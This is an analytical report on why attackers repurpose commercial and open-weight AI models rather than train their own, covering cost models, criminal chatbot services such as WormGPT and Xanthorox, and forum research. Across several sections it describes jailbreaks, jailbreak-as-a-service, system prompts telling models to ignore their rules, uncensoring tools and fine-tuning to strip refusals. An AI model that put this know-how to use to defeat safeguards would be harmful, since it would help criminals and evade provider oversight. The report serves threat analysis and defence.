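# Why capable attackers repurpose deployed AI models instead of training their own

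## What ways does an attacker have of getting an AI model?

Spies, organised criminals and lone hackers use general-purpose AI models, the software behind chatbots and coding assistants, to write malicious code, sort stolen data and run parts of a break-in with little human help. Nearly all of them use a model that a company or research group trained for ordinary customers instead of building their own. They get it by paying for access, stealing someone else's access or downloading a copy. How much each route costs and who can interfere with it depend largely on how developers make and release models.

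### How developers make and release a model

A model of this kind is a very large file of numbers called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one small processing unit in a network acts on another. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026) compares weights to the knobs and dials on a machine. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers set a model's weights in stages. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model with broad knowledge that still needs work before it suits a particular job.

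That work is post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data to change how the model behaves, and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward some outputs and penalise others. It also includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse requests such as those for working malware or help with a weapon. The tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, so someone who can change the weights can train it out. Many developers add a classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks or flags the harmful ones. The classifier is not part of the original model's weights, so it protects only copies of the model that someone chooses to run with it.

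A developer can then release the model in two main ways. With a commercial model, the weights stay on the provider's servers and customers send requests over the internet. Their software does this through an interface called an API, using an API key, a secret code that the provider uses to identify and bill the customer. Every request passes through the provider's machines, and the provider can close a customer's account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and modify them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are released. The developer also cannot see what people do with an open-weight model.

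Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, are mostly commercial. But a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

### From training a model to stealing access to one

An attacker can get an AI model in seven ways, which the table lists roughly from most to least expensive. The order can change with usage, since heavy use of a commercial model can cost more than running a small downloaded one.

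| Route | Who controls the weights | Who sees the requests | Who can cut the user off | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch | The attacker | The attacker alone | Nobody, unless the attacker rents the chips | A full research team |
| Distil a stronger model | The attacker, for the new model | The stronger model's provider during the copying; afterwards the attacker alone | The provider, but only during the copying | High |
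| Fine-tune or uncensor an open-weight model | The attacker | The attacker alone | Nobody after the download | Moderate, and falling |
| Run an open-weight model as it is | The attacker | The attacker alone | Nobody after the download | Low for small models, high for the largest |
| Buy a wrapper | Usually the provider behind it | The seller and the provider | The seller and the provider | Very low |
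| Hold a commercial account | The provider | The provider | The provider | Low, plus some skill at getting round refusals |
| Use stolen access | Usually the provider | The provider and any reseller in between | The provider, the reseller and the rightful owner | High for the thief, low for the thief's customers |

Going down the table, the attacker mostly pays less and depends on more people.

Training a model from scratch would give an attacker complete privacy and control, but a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, a study of criminal forums, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) judge that essentially nobody in the cybercrime underground has the means or knowledge to develop a frontier model.

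Distillation, which is much cheaper, means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" so that the student gains some of the teacher's abilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. But the method needs a strong teacher, so it cannot by itself produce a model beyond the frontier, and the provider of a commercial teacher may notice the copying while it is happening. The best-known accusations of such copying are against AI companies, not hackers. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused Chinese AI firms of trying to extract and replicate Claude's capabilities, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

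An attacker who starts from an open-weight model avoids nearly all of the expense of training one. The usual obstacle is the model's safety training, which attackers usually get around by using an uncensored model, an open-weight model that somebody has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Until November 2025, altering a model this way took a working knowledge of its internals. Then a public tool reduced the job to a single command, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). Most users don't need even that tool, because they can download a model that someone else has altered. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse open weights into four tiers: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and actors with resources like those of a model's developer. They worry most about tiers sharing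 their work, because one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for everyone else. Michigan Public counted over 6,000 models altered by one popular uncensoring method on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, by May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

Hardware is the other constraint. 10a Labs found that 41% of the uncensored models and copies in its collection had between three and eight billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card. The largest open-weight models, which are nearest the frontier, take substantial computing power and expertise to run, so Tse and colleagues expect the main danger from them to come from well-resourced groups. An attacker who wants to keep requests private therefore has to accept a weaker model or buy powerful hardware.

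An attacker can avoid the technical work altogether by using a wrapper, a thin product that forwards requests to another company's model under a new name. One example is KawaiiGPT, a free tool that appeared in 2025. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, set it up in less than five minutes on most Linux systems. *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, which Ciancaglini and Sancho wrote for the security company Trend Micro, found that KawaiiGPT relied on existing commercial models, including DeepSeek and Google's Gemini, although its makers presented it as a custom-built model. Such products depend on a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards were meant to prevent. Selling ready-made access to a jailbroken model, usually by subscription, is called jailbreak-as-a-service. Some criminal services run on uncensored models instead, and *Consiglieres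 in the Shadow* (2025) found forum users swapping scripts for building cheap alternatives based on such models.

An attacker can also open an account under a real or false name. This gives them access to a strong model at the ordinary price, but the provider can monitor what they do. Well-funded groups do this too. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude and that the company considers Chinese and state-sponsored.

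Attackers with stolen access can use the same models at someone else's expense. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists three things a thief gains from an API key: something to sell, free computing, and cover, because the activity appears under the rightful owner's name. One French-speaking political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Others buy access from brokers or from a relay service, which pools many accounts or keys and passes users' requests through them to a commercial model. These customers also take risks. According to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026), the operator of one illicit reseller could read every customer's prompts. Anthropic found another that secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model while stealing their passwords.

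A thief can also take over a model that is already running. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who built an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks by itself, to find and seize models that other people had left exposed. If the victim runs the model on its own server, no AI company is monitoring it, and only the victim or the server's host can shut it down.

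### Where a safeguard can sit

These routes leave three places for safeguards. The first is the weights, which developers shape through safety training and can try to keep free of dangerous knowledge by filtering the training data. The second is the point of access, the provider's API and accounts, where the provider can use classifiers, identity checks, bans and trusted access, which gives verified users abilities withheld from the general public. The third is downstream distribution, which includes the sites that host open-weight models, the app stores, and the businesses that resell access or build products on top of it. Tse and colleagues regard these intermediaries as the main remaining way to check who uses a model and how once its developer has released the weights.

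A safeguard can exist in any of these places without hindering anyone. A binding safeguard changes what an attacker can do or how much money or effort that takes. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe malware, reported in 2025, that contacts a commercial model from inside the victim's computer and asks it for fresh code. The malware needs an API key to do this, so it loses its source of code once the provider discovers the attack and revokes the key. Its author could have the malware download a whole model instead, but a download of ten gigabytes or more is hard to hide, so revoking keys is a binding safeguard even though attackers have a way around it.

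Some developers publish guard models alongside open weights to screen requests, but anyone who holds the weights can switch the guard models off. Tse and colleagues still recommend them because they prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated users, though they may do nothing to stop a professional team.

Safeguards that sometimes fail can still hinder attackers. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. On a commercial model, each failed attempt takes time and gives the provider a chance to detect the attack.

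The harder problem is displacement, in which a blocked attacker moves to another model, account or supplier. If a banned user opens a new account within the hour, or switches to an open-weight model that does the job equally well, the ban has barely hindered them. A block's effect depends on how much worse the attacker's next best option is, and that gap shrinks whenever a better open-weight model comes out.

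### Capable attackers and their older tools

In this report, a capable attacker is a person or group, of any size or budget, that can run targeted or multi-victim operations, whether state-backed, criminal or political. The cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 include a suspected Russian espionage operation with more than 20 target organisations, affiliates of the extortion collective ShinyHunters, and the lone political hacker with the stolen keys, who took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform. Anthropic's investigators concluded that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. The term excludes beginners who ask a chatbot for one phishing email, and probably most people who post on criminal forums.

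Attackers have long taken over tools that others built for legitimate purposes. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and the testers' software works just as well without permission. Hughes and colleagues trace the wider practice of reusing other people's tools to the 1990s, when beginners ran programs written by more skilled hackers, often with little idea how they worked. A market in ready-made services developed later, and most cybercrime now uses existing scripts, templates and components. New classes of attack usually come from academics, security companies and governments. Criminals adapt these attacks and rarely invent their own, because the underground has no research budget.

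Attackers also repurpose existing AI tools. Anthropic documented a Russian-speaking criminal who targeted live websites with an open-source penetration-testing platform that uses AI agents to do the work. Security practitioners have long used "living off the land" to describe attacks that rely on tools already present in the victim's systems. Anthropic's investigators extend the phrase to intruders who find a victim's AI keys and use them to continue their operation.

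The comparison fits open-weight models better than commercial ones. Like a copied penetration-testing program, a downloaded model runs on the attacker's own computer, where its maker can't monitor it. A commercial model stays on the provider's servers, so the provider can monitor its use and withdraw access partway through an operation.

Outsiders learn about attackers' choices mainly from threat reports and forum studies. AI providers and security firms publish threat reports, such as Anthropic's or Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). These draw largely on activity that the firms themselves detected, so they reveal little about anyone running a downloaded model in private. Forum studies draw on what criminals tell one another. Hughes and colleagues used an archive of more than 100 million posts and messages spanning over 15 years, but it covers the underground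 at large, not state services or serious organised crime.

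## What would it cost an attacker to train a model?

The computing cost of a private model depends on how capable the attacker needs it to be. Fine-tuning a small existing model can cost about $12, while training a frontier model from scratch, as the leading AI companies do, could cost several billion dollars.

### What developers spend

Cost estimates usually cover only the final training run, the one that produces the released model. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the cost of the most expensive run to date, using data from the research group Epoch AI. By July 2026 that cost had reached hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of training GPT-4 in 2023. Some strong models cost much less. In a statement republished by the programmer Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

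Developers spend most of their research computing budget on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on final runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released. Denain and Wu also examined two much smaller Chinese developers, which had to disclose their spending when they went public. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing, 23% of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, 12% of it on final runs. Excluding its video models, whose cost is especially uncertain, MiniMax spent roughly $17 million on final runs. That is a useful low estimate of an attacker's bill, because it is what training would cost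 if the attacker got everything right the first time.

An attacker might be able to skip the experiments by copying what already works. Developers that follow the leading labs can learn a lot from published research and can train on a stronger model's outputs. If copying let them run far fewer experiments, final training runs should take up a larger share of their budgets than of OpenAI's. MiniMax's spending fits that prediction but Z.ai's doesn't, so Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

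An attacker would also need staff. MiniMax spent $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $72 million in the first six, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the development costs of frontier models such as GPT-4, hardware for 47–67% and energy for only 2–6%.

Training also takes a large amount of text, which developers measure in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on almost 13 trillion tokens, which Our World in Data equates to more than 2,000 times the text of English Wikipedia. The final training run alone can take months, and Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a rival who starts later with better chips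 and methods can overtake them.

Smaller jobs are far cheaper. Denain and Wu convert computation into money with a formula that works at any scale:

cost = [arithmetic operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × share of that speed achieved × 3,600)] × price per chip-hour

The first three rows of the table are calculated costs, not reported prices. They assume a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, which achieves 15–35% of that in ordinary training and rents for $1.50–$3.00 an hour. They also use a standard rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per weight for every token. The calculations use the middle of both ranges, 25% and $2.25, and using the ends instead would roughly halve or double the costs.

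| Training job | Computing cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a model of 8 billion weights on 100 million tokens | About $12 | Calculated |
| Train a model of 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens | About $300 | Calculated |
| Train a model of 8 billion weights on 13 trillion tokens | About $1.6 million | Calculated |
| MiniMax's final runs, without video models | About $17 million | Calculated from Denain and Wu |
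| OpenAI's final runs, 2024 | About $500 million | Denain and Wu |
| All of OpenAI's research computing, 2024 | About $5 billion | Denain and Wu |

The calculated rows leave out labour and failed attempts. For the fine-tune, collecting good examples would cost far more than the computing.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes fine-tuning possible on a home computer. A model stores its weights in large grids of numbers. LoRA keeps each grid fixed during training, trains two much thinner ones, and then adds their product to the original. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, two grids 16 numbers wide contain less than 1% as many numbers to train. Hughes and colleagues cite research showing that communities that produce child sexual abuse material already retrain models this way, to suit their purposes and to get around restrictions.

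### Getting the chips

Money alone doesn't get an attacker the necessary chips. The $1.6 million job in the table takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A server with eight chips would need ten years to finish it, while a thousand chips would need a month.

Buying a thousand chips would cost tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the price of an AI chip at tens of thousands of dollars and notes that demand still exceeds supply. There are few alternative sources because one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

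Even China, which has both money and a chip industry, has trouble getting enough computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Smuggling is a way round American export controls, and Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. But smuggling on that scale takes capital and trading companies that few criminal groups have.

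Renting chips is cheaper and quicker than buying them, but the attacker loses some of the privacy that training a model was meant to provide. The owner of the chips knows who is paying and can stop the job. Renting a thousand chips for a month under a false name is also probably much harder than opening a chatbot account under one.

### A simple cost model

What matters to an attacker is the cost of each operation, such as one intrusion or one fraud campaign. For any way of getting a model, that cost is:

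C = F ÷ N + u + p × L

- C is the cost per operation.
- F is the fixed cost, meaning everything the attacker spends before the first operation, such as training, hardware and staff.
- N is the number of operations the attacker carries out over the model's useful life.
- u is the usage cost of one operation, such as API fees, a share of a subscription, or electricity.
- p is the chance that a supplier cuts the attacker off during an operation.
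- L is the loss when that happens, including wasted work, the price of new access and any exposure.

The attacker chooses the option with the lowest C among those capable enough for the task. For hacking, the capability requirement often favours renting a model over using a free one, because the strongest open-weight model in October 2026 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An attacker who needs capabilities that appeared in the last six months has to get them from a commercial provider.

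Of the five inputs, p and L are the hardest to estimate. The difficulty with p is that providers know how many accounts they close but not how many attackers they miss. L varies enormously between attackers. A scammer who loses an account may lose an afternoon's work. For malware that fetches its code through an API key, Ciancaglini and Sancho describe revoking the key as effectively a kill switch, so L is the value of the whole campaign.

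### Training compared with a criminal subscription

Xanthorox, a criminal chatbot service that appears to run on a mainstream company's model, costs $300 a month. Suppose a subscriber carries out four operations a month for a year, or 48 operations (N) at $75 each (u). Suppose, pessimistically, that half of them end in a cut-off that costs $10,000.

An attacker could instead train a model on MiniMax's budget. The low estimate of F is the $17 million for final runs. A fuller estimate is about $190 million, the sum of the company's $141 million of research computing and $48 million of staff costs. This is too high for a single model because it covers several models and staff who do no research. In the table, the finished model is assumed to be free to run and impossible to cut off, which favours training as much as possible.

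| Option | F ÷ N | u | p × L | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $0 | $75 | $5,000 | $5,075 |
| Training, final runs only | $354,000 | $0 | $0 | $354,000 |
| Training, fuller budget | $3.96 million | $0 | $0 | $3.96 million |

Even at the low figure of $17 million, training costs about 70 times as much as renting. That sum would pay for the subscription for about 4,700 years, and $190 million would pay for about 53,000. The values of N, p and L here are invented, but renting remains cheaper even if they change a lot. With the same number of operations and the same chance of a cut-off, each cut-off would have to cost the subscriber about $700,000 for renting to cost as much as the cheaper training run.

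### Training compared with rented expert work

A $300 chatbot can't do what a frontier model can, so a fairer test is a task that needs a frontier model. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes such a task, done as legitimate research. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and was designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model, found an attack that halved the effective length of HAWK's keys. The work took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of API usage. The one researcher who guided the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the branch of cryptography involved, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

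Anthropic's spending is a closer benchmark here than MiniMax's budget, because a model of MiniMax's class might well have failed. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025, which would pay for 41,000 projects like the HAWK one.

Even that comparison flatters ownership, because the owner of a model still has to pay to run it. In general, training pays off only when:

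N > F ÷ (C of renting − running cost of owning)

Owning the model would save an attacker little on each project. Anthropic's reported gross margin for 2025 was 40%, so if that margin applied to the HAWK project, serving the model cost around $60,000. An owner who ran the model just as efficiently would save $40,000 per project and would need more than 100,000 such projects to recover $4.1 billion.

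The $100,000 doesn't include the cost of checking the answer. In a companion project, the same model took a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption standard, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was right. The HAWK attack was easier to check because it could be run. Most things an attacker would want, such as a working break-in, can be checked the same way.

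Unlike Anthropic's researchers, an attacker who sent similar requests would also risk being banned halfway through. If an attacker had an even chance of losing the full $100,000, the expected cost would rise to $150,000. That is expensive for a lone criminal, but a tiny fraction of the cost of training a model that could do the same work.

### Why a trained model loses its value

So far the model has assumed fixed prices, but they are falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.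 Costs fall fastest just after AI first reaches a level of performance, by about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

For someone who rents, u falls without any effort on their part. If the average rate held for work like the HAWK attack, the $100,000 project would cost about $7,700 a year later. That is a big assumption, since Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. A criminal subscriber would benefit only if the seller also passed the saving on.

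The owner of a fixed model gets little of this saving. Cheaper chips and better software help somewhat, but much of the saving comes from switching to a newer model that does the same work with less computation, as in the move from o3 to Luna. An owner who switches wastes the F already spent.

Free alternatives shorten a model's useful life further. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind the best models in hacking ability, anyone who secretly trained a model equal to today's best would have about that long before others could download an equivalent for free. A $500 million training run would lose about $77 million in value a month. People who download models avoid this loss because they paid nothing for the old model and can switch to the next one as soon as it comes out.

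Legitimate developers' models have the same short lifespans, and even with millions of customers, these developers struggle to recover their costs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI earned about $6 billion from its GPT-5 models. That was roughly enough to cover running the models, staff, marketing and administration, but not the research and development as well. An attacker who trained a model could spread the cost by selling access to other criminals, but every customer would make discovery more likely.

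The economist Alex Tabarrok draws a wider conclusion from the same data in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026). He argues that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because frontier models are quickly becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Falling prices do weaken the cost argument for leaving a commercial provider, but they don't help attackers whose main worry is exposure, because cheaper usage reduces u but not p × L.

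### Why criminals do little research

Training is a bad investment under the cost model, and criminals would find it hard to make that investment anyway. Hughes and colleagues use innovation research, which studies how new technologies develop and spread, to compare cybercrime groups with start-ups. A legitimate start-up can raise money from investors, hire openly and lose money for years while it makes an idea work. A cybercrime group has no major source of outside capital and few reliable ways to learn from others' work. Competitors may prey on it, the police may arrest its members, and it loses people it needs to well-paid technology jobs. New criminal methods therefore mature slowly, and many fail before they reach any scale.

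Criminals innovate mostly in how they apply mature products, organise their work and make money. The most successful technology services for organised crime follow this pattern too. Hughes and colleagues cite EncroChat, an encrypted phone service, and its successors, which specialist suppliers developed largely by redesigning existing systems. Fine-tuning and jailbreaking are similar, since both start with someone else's finished product.

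One website using the name of WormGPT, an early criminal chatbot, claims to have raised over $3 million from 147 investors to build an unrestricted model. Ciancaglini and Sancho are suspicious of the figure. Even if it is true, it would cover less than a fifth of MiniMax's $17 million.

This argument is strongest for the forum users Hughes and colleagues studied. It is weaker for a ransomware gang that has taken in tens of millions of dollars and could afford the computing. But the gang would still have to recruit researchers and find chips to replace something it can rent for a few hundred dollars. The gang may not need AI at all. Hughes and colleagues point out that old scripts that already fit a criminal's business can be cheaper than any new technology. In the cost model, those scripts are another option with F close to zero.

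### When owning a model makes sense

The case for owning a model is clearest for narrow tasks. Suppose an attacker spends $12 on computing and $2,000 on labour to fine-tune a small model that writes one kind of scam message, and runs it on a computer they already own. Over 48 operations, that costs about $42 each, compared with $75 for the Xanthorox subscription, and nobody can cut off the attacker's access. But the small model may not be capable enough. At the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho judged that none of the uncensored models on Hugging Face was as powerful as the adapted Gemini model they believed was behind Xanthorox.

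A commercial model can be cheaper than a private one even at very high volume. At Luna's price for a science question, a million answers cost $400. Renting one chip for a month at $2.25 an hour costs about $1,640, which would buy some four million of those answers. Volume matters more for its effect on p, because an operation that sends millions of similar requests gives the provider many more chances to notice it. A spammer may therefore want a private model even if it costs more to use.

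A great need for secrecy makes L large, but it usually favours downloading a model over training one. A spy agency that bought a server with eight chips at $30,000 each, ran an open-weight model on it and used it for 100 operations would spend $2,400 per operation on the chips. If renting carried a one-in-five chance of exposure per operation, and running costs were similar, the server would pay for itself once exposure cost the agency more than $12,000, as it surely would for most spy agencies. If the agency instead trained its own model for $190 million, exposure would have to cost more than $9.5 million to justify the expense, and even then training would be worth considering only if no downloadable model could do the job.

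A state can afford the fixed cost more easily than anyone else, and can spread it over military, intelligence and civilian uses, which raises N. Hughes and colleagues expect any genuinely new criminal or hostile uses of AI to come from places with large research budgets and clear incentives, such as state security services. They also expect these uses to be slow to reach real operations. Even a state needs a particular reason to pay for a model that a free one may match within a year, such as a task that no commercial developer trains for or data too secret to send to a supplier.

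## What do criminal markets sell, and do buyers find it useful?

Sellers on criminal forums and Telegram channels have advertised chatbots for hackers and fraudsters since 2023, often describing them as models built for crime. Almost every one that investigators have identified ran on a model someone else had trained. Forum users who tried these products mostly found them disappointing.

### WormGPT and the services of 2023

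WormGPT, the best known of these products, went on sale in 2023. According to Unit 42, it was reportedly based on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, and its creator claimed to have fine-tuned the model on malware, descriptions of software exploits and phishing templates. According to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, the journalist Brian Krebs identified the creator, who then closed the service and blamed media pressure. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) dates the closure to August 2023.

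Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, studied the market in that first year. They searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums and found only 25 that advertised a criminal chatbot, covering 14 services. They also found 198 free projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two legitimate sites where anyone can publish a chatbot that runs on an existing model. They counted a project only if it could produce malicious code that compiled, a readable phishing email or a working scam page.

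To find out which model a service used, the researchers read its source code where they had it and otherwise watched its network traffic. They identified eight models behind the services and projects, and no criminal group had built any of them from scratch. OpenAI's models came up most often. BadGPT and XXXGPT ran on GPT-3.5, and EscapeGPT's traffic contained the name of the same model next to a label for the jailbreak. FreedomGPT seemed to use an uncensored version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2.

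Most of the services charged a monthly subscription. WormGPT cost €109 a month and the most expensive, BLACKHATGPT, cost $199, while DarkGPT charged 78 cents for 50 messages. A conventional worm, a program that spreads itself from computer to computer, sold for $399 at the time. Some of the chatbots produced usable output. DarkGPT and EscapeGPT were good at writing malicious code that compiled and that VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, did not flag. This is a weak test of usefulness, because code can compile and still fail against a real target.

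Other services delivered nothing. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access, although the websites promised to email it automatically once the payment cleared. Forum users had the same complaint about WormGPT. The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious when the researchers asked what it could do, and refused to sell.

The study's best-known figure is the $28,325 that two cryptocurrency addresses used by WormGPT took in between 20 July and 12 September 2023. These payments show that people wanted the product, but some buyers may have got nothing for their money. The business was also small. At that rate, it would have needed nearly 90 years to earn the $17 million that MiniMax's final training runs cost.

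The services depended heavily on their suppliers. Lin and colleagues obtained working copies of nine, but only four still ran by March 2024. Two had lost their websites. The other three, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT, stopped working because OpenAI retired two old models in January.

### What the later products ran on

New sellers soon took over the WormGPT name. The security company Cato Networks examined two products that used it on BreachForums, a criminal forum. One, which appeared in February 2025, was a wrapper around Grok, a commercial model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The other, from October 2024, used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. Both used a system prompt, a standing instruction that a chatbot's operator places before every conversation, to tell the model to ignore its own rules.

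The two products looked alike to customers, but a provider could stop only the one that used xAI's API. Vitaly Simonovich of Cato told The Record that xAI could in theory recognise the product's system prompt in API traffic and revoke the seller's keys, although he expected repeated rounds of blocking and evasion. Mistral cannot cut off the other product this way, because Mixtral's weights are public.

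The table compares the main products that investigators have described since then.

| Product | Price | What the seller said about the model | What investigators found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT versions on BreachForums | Typically €60–100 a month or €550 a year; some sellers offer a private setup for €5,000 | Uncensored | Grok in one, Mixtral in the other | The Record |
| WormGPT 4 | $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for life | Nothing | Unknown | Unit 42 |
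| KawaiiGPT | Free | Custom-built | DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2 | Ciancaglini and Sancho |
| Xanthorox | $300 a month | Uncensored and run on its own servers | Several commercial products, including Gemini | Google Threat Intelligence Group |

WormGPT 4 went on sale around the end of September 2025. When Unit 42 asked it for a program to lock every PDF on a Windows computer, it produced a working script, which Unit 42 calls rudimentary, and a ransom note that gave the victim 72 hours to pay. The product's Telegram channel had 571 subscribers, and if all of them had bought lifetime access, the sellers would have made about $126,000. Lifetime access costs less than five months at the monthly rate. A seller who pays a model provider for each request would lose money on any lifetime customer who stayed long enough, so the pricing suggests that WormGPT 4's sellers don't expect the service to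 last.

Unit 42 got KawaiiGPT to write a phishing email from an invented bank, a script for moving between Linux computers inside a network, and a script for copying a victim's emails. Unit 42 found nothing very new in the code, though it might save a beginner some reading. KawaiiGPT's creator reported just over 500 registered users, and its Telegram channel had 180 members in November 2025.

Xanthorox was the most elaborate of these products, with a chatbot and a coding agent that ran on the customer's own computer. Its maker advertised it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI". Ciancaglini and Sancho, who examined it from the outside, concluded that it was disguising requests and passing them to one or more mainstream models. Some of the requests that customers paid $300 a month to keep private were reaching Gemini, so Google could investigate directly. It found that the maker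 had assembled Xanthorox from four open-source programs and several companies' models.

Google Threat Intelligence Group says Google disabled all the accounts and projects it had linked to Xanthorox. Xanthorox seems to have stayed in business, since Rapid7 still listed it among the main criminal AI tools four months later, in June 2026. Rapid7 does not say which model Xanthorox was using by then.

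By the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho found no homegrown model running on criminals' own servers. A handful of established jailbreak-as-a-service sellers had replaced the new brands that used to appear every week. Google's analysts also found that criminals struggle to develop their own models. Rapid7 describes most products as wrappers, fine-tuned open-weight models or old services under new names, with unstable prices and a fair number of outright scams. There are a few signs of greater ambition. Cato saw some evidence of criminals recruiting AI specialists, and Rapid7 reports that professional-grade systems can cost thousands of dollars. However, all these investigators looked mainly at products on sale, so they could have missed a model that a gang had trained for its own use and had no reason to advertise.

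A subscriber mostly pays the seller to keep a jailbreak working and to hold the accounts. The seller takes on some of the work of dealing with bans, but the subscriber can still be cut off. If one careless customer attracts the model provider's attention, every customer may lose access at once. Buyers also have few ways to check which model they are using, and they can't get a refund through the courts.

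### How researchers studied the buyers

Sales pages and test purchases are weak evidence of whether customers can do anything useful with these products. The best evidence comes from Hughes and colleagues, who read what forum users told one another. They first searched their archive for words connected with AI, then removed threads that began before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. This left 97,895 threads running to 10 December 2025. Many had little to do with AI, because the search terms included words as broad as "model" and "prompt".

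The researchers then sorted the threads with a topic model, a program that groups texts by similarity of meaning. It found 122 topics, of which they judged 11 to be about AI. None of the 11 ever had more than 100 new threads a month. These counts probably understate interest in AI, because the program failed to assign a topic to 43.7% of the threads from a set of boards known to be about AI.

Two of the researchers also read and analysed 3,203 threads. They drew 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics. A small, locally run AI model picked the other 2,603 as relevant to AI-assisted coding or hacking. About four in five of these were relevant, but the selection was skewed towards long discussions of coding and missed more common uses of AI altogether. The random threads corrected for this, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions to get a better sense of the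 forums.

### What forum users said

Hughes and colleagues use the term "Dark AI" for chatbots sold as unrestricted tools for crime. Forum users were eager to get them but said little about using them. They asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking, and excitedly posted excerpts in which a chatbot discussed crime in very general terms. Those who asked a chatbot for code often complained that the code didn't work without an expert's help. The researchers found no significant evidence that anyone had successfully used Dark AI to learn hacking, or that any beginner had built a working tool with it.

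In a farewell post, people who said they had developed one much-reported product agreed with the critics. They called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said anyone could get the same results with a well-known jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues don't name the product, but according to the post it was built on GPT-J 6B, the model reportedly behind WormGPT.

Talk of Dark AI declined from early 2024, and users turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. This worked well at first, but from late 2024 they complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week, sometimes within days. Many thought DeepSeek was less strict than the American models. Others moved to open-weight models on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model. They found these models slower and much less capable, and running them took a lot of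 computing power.

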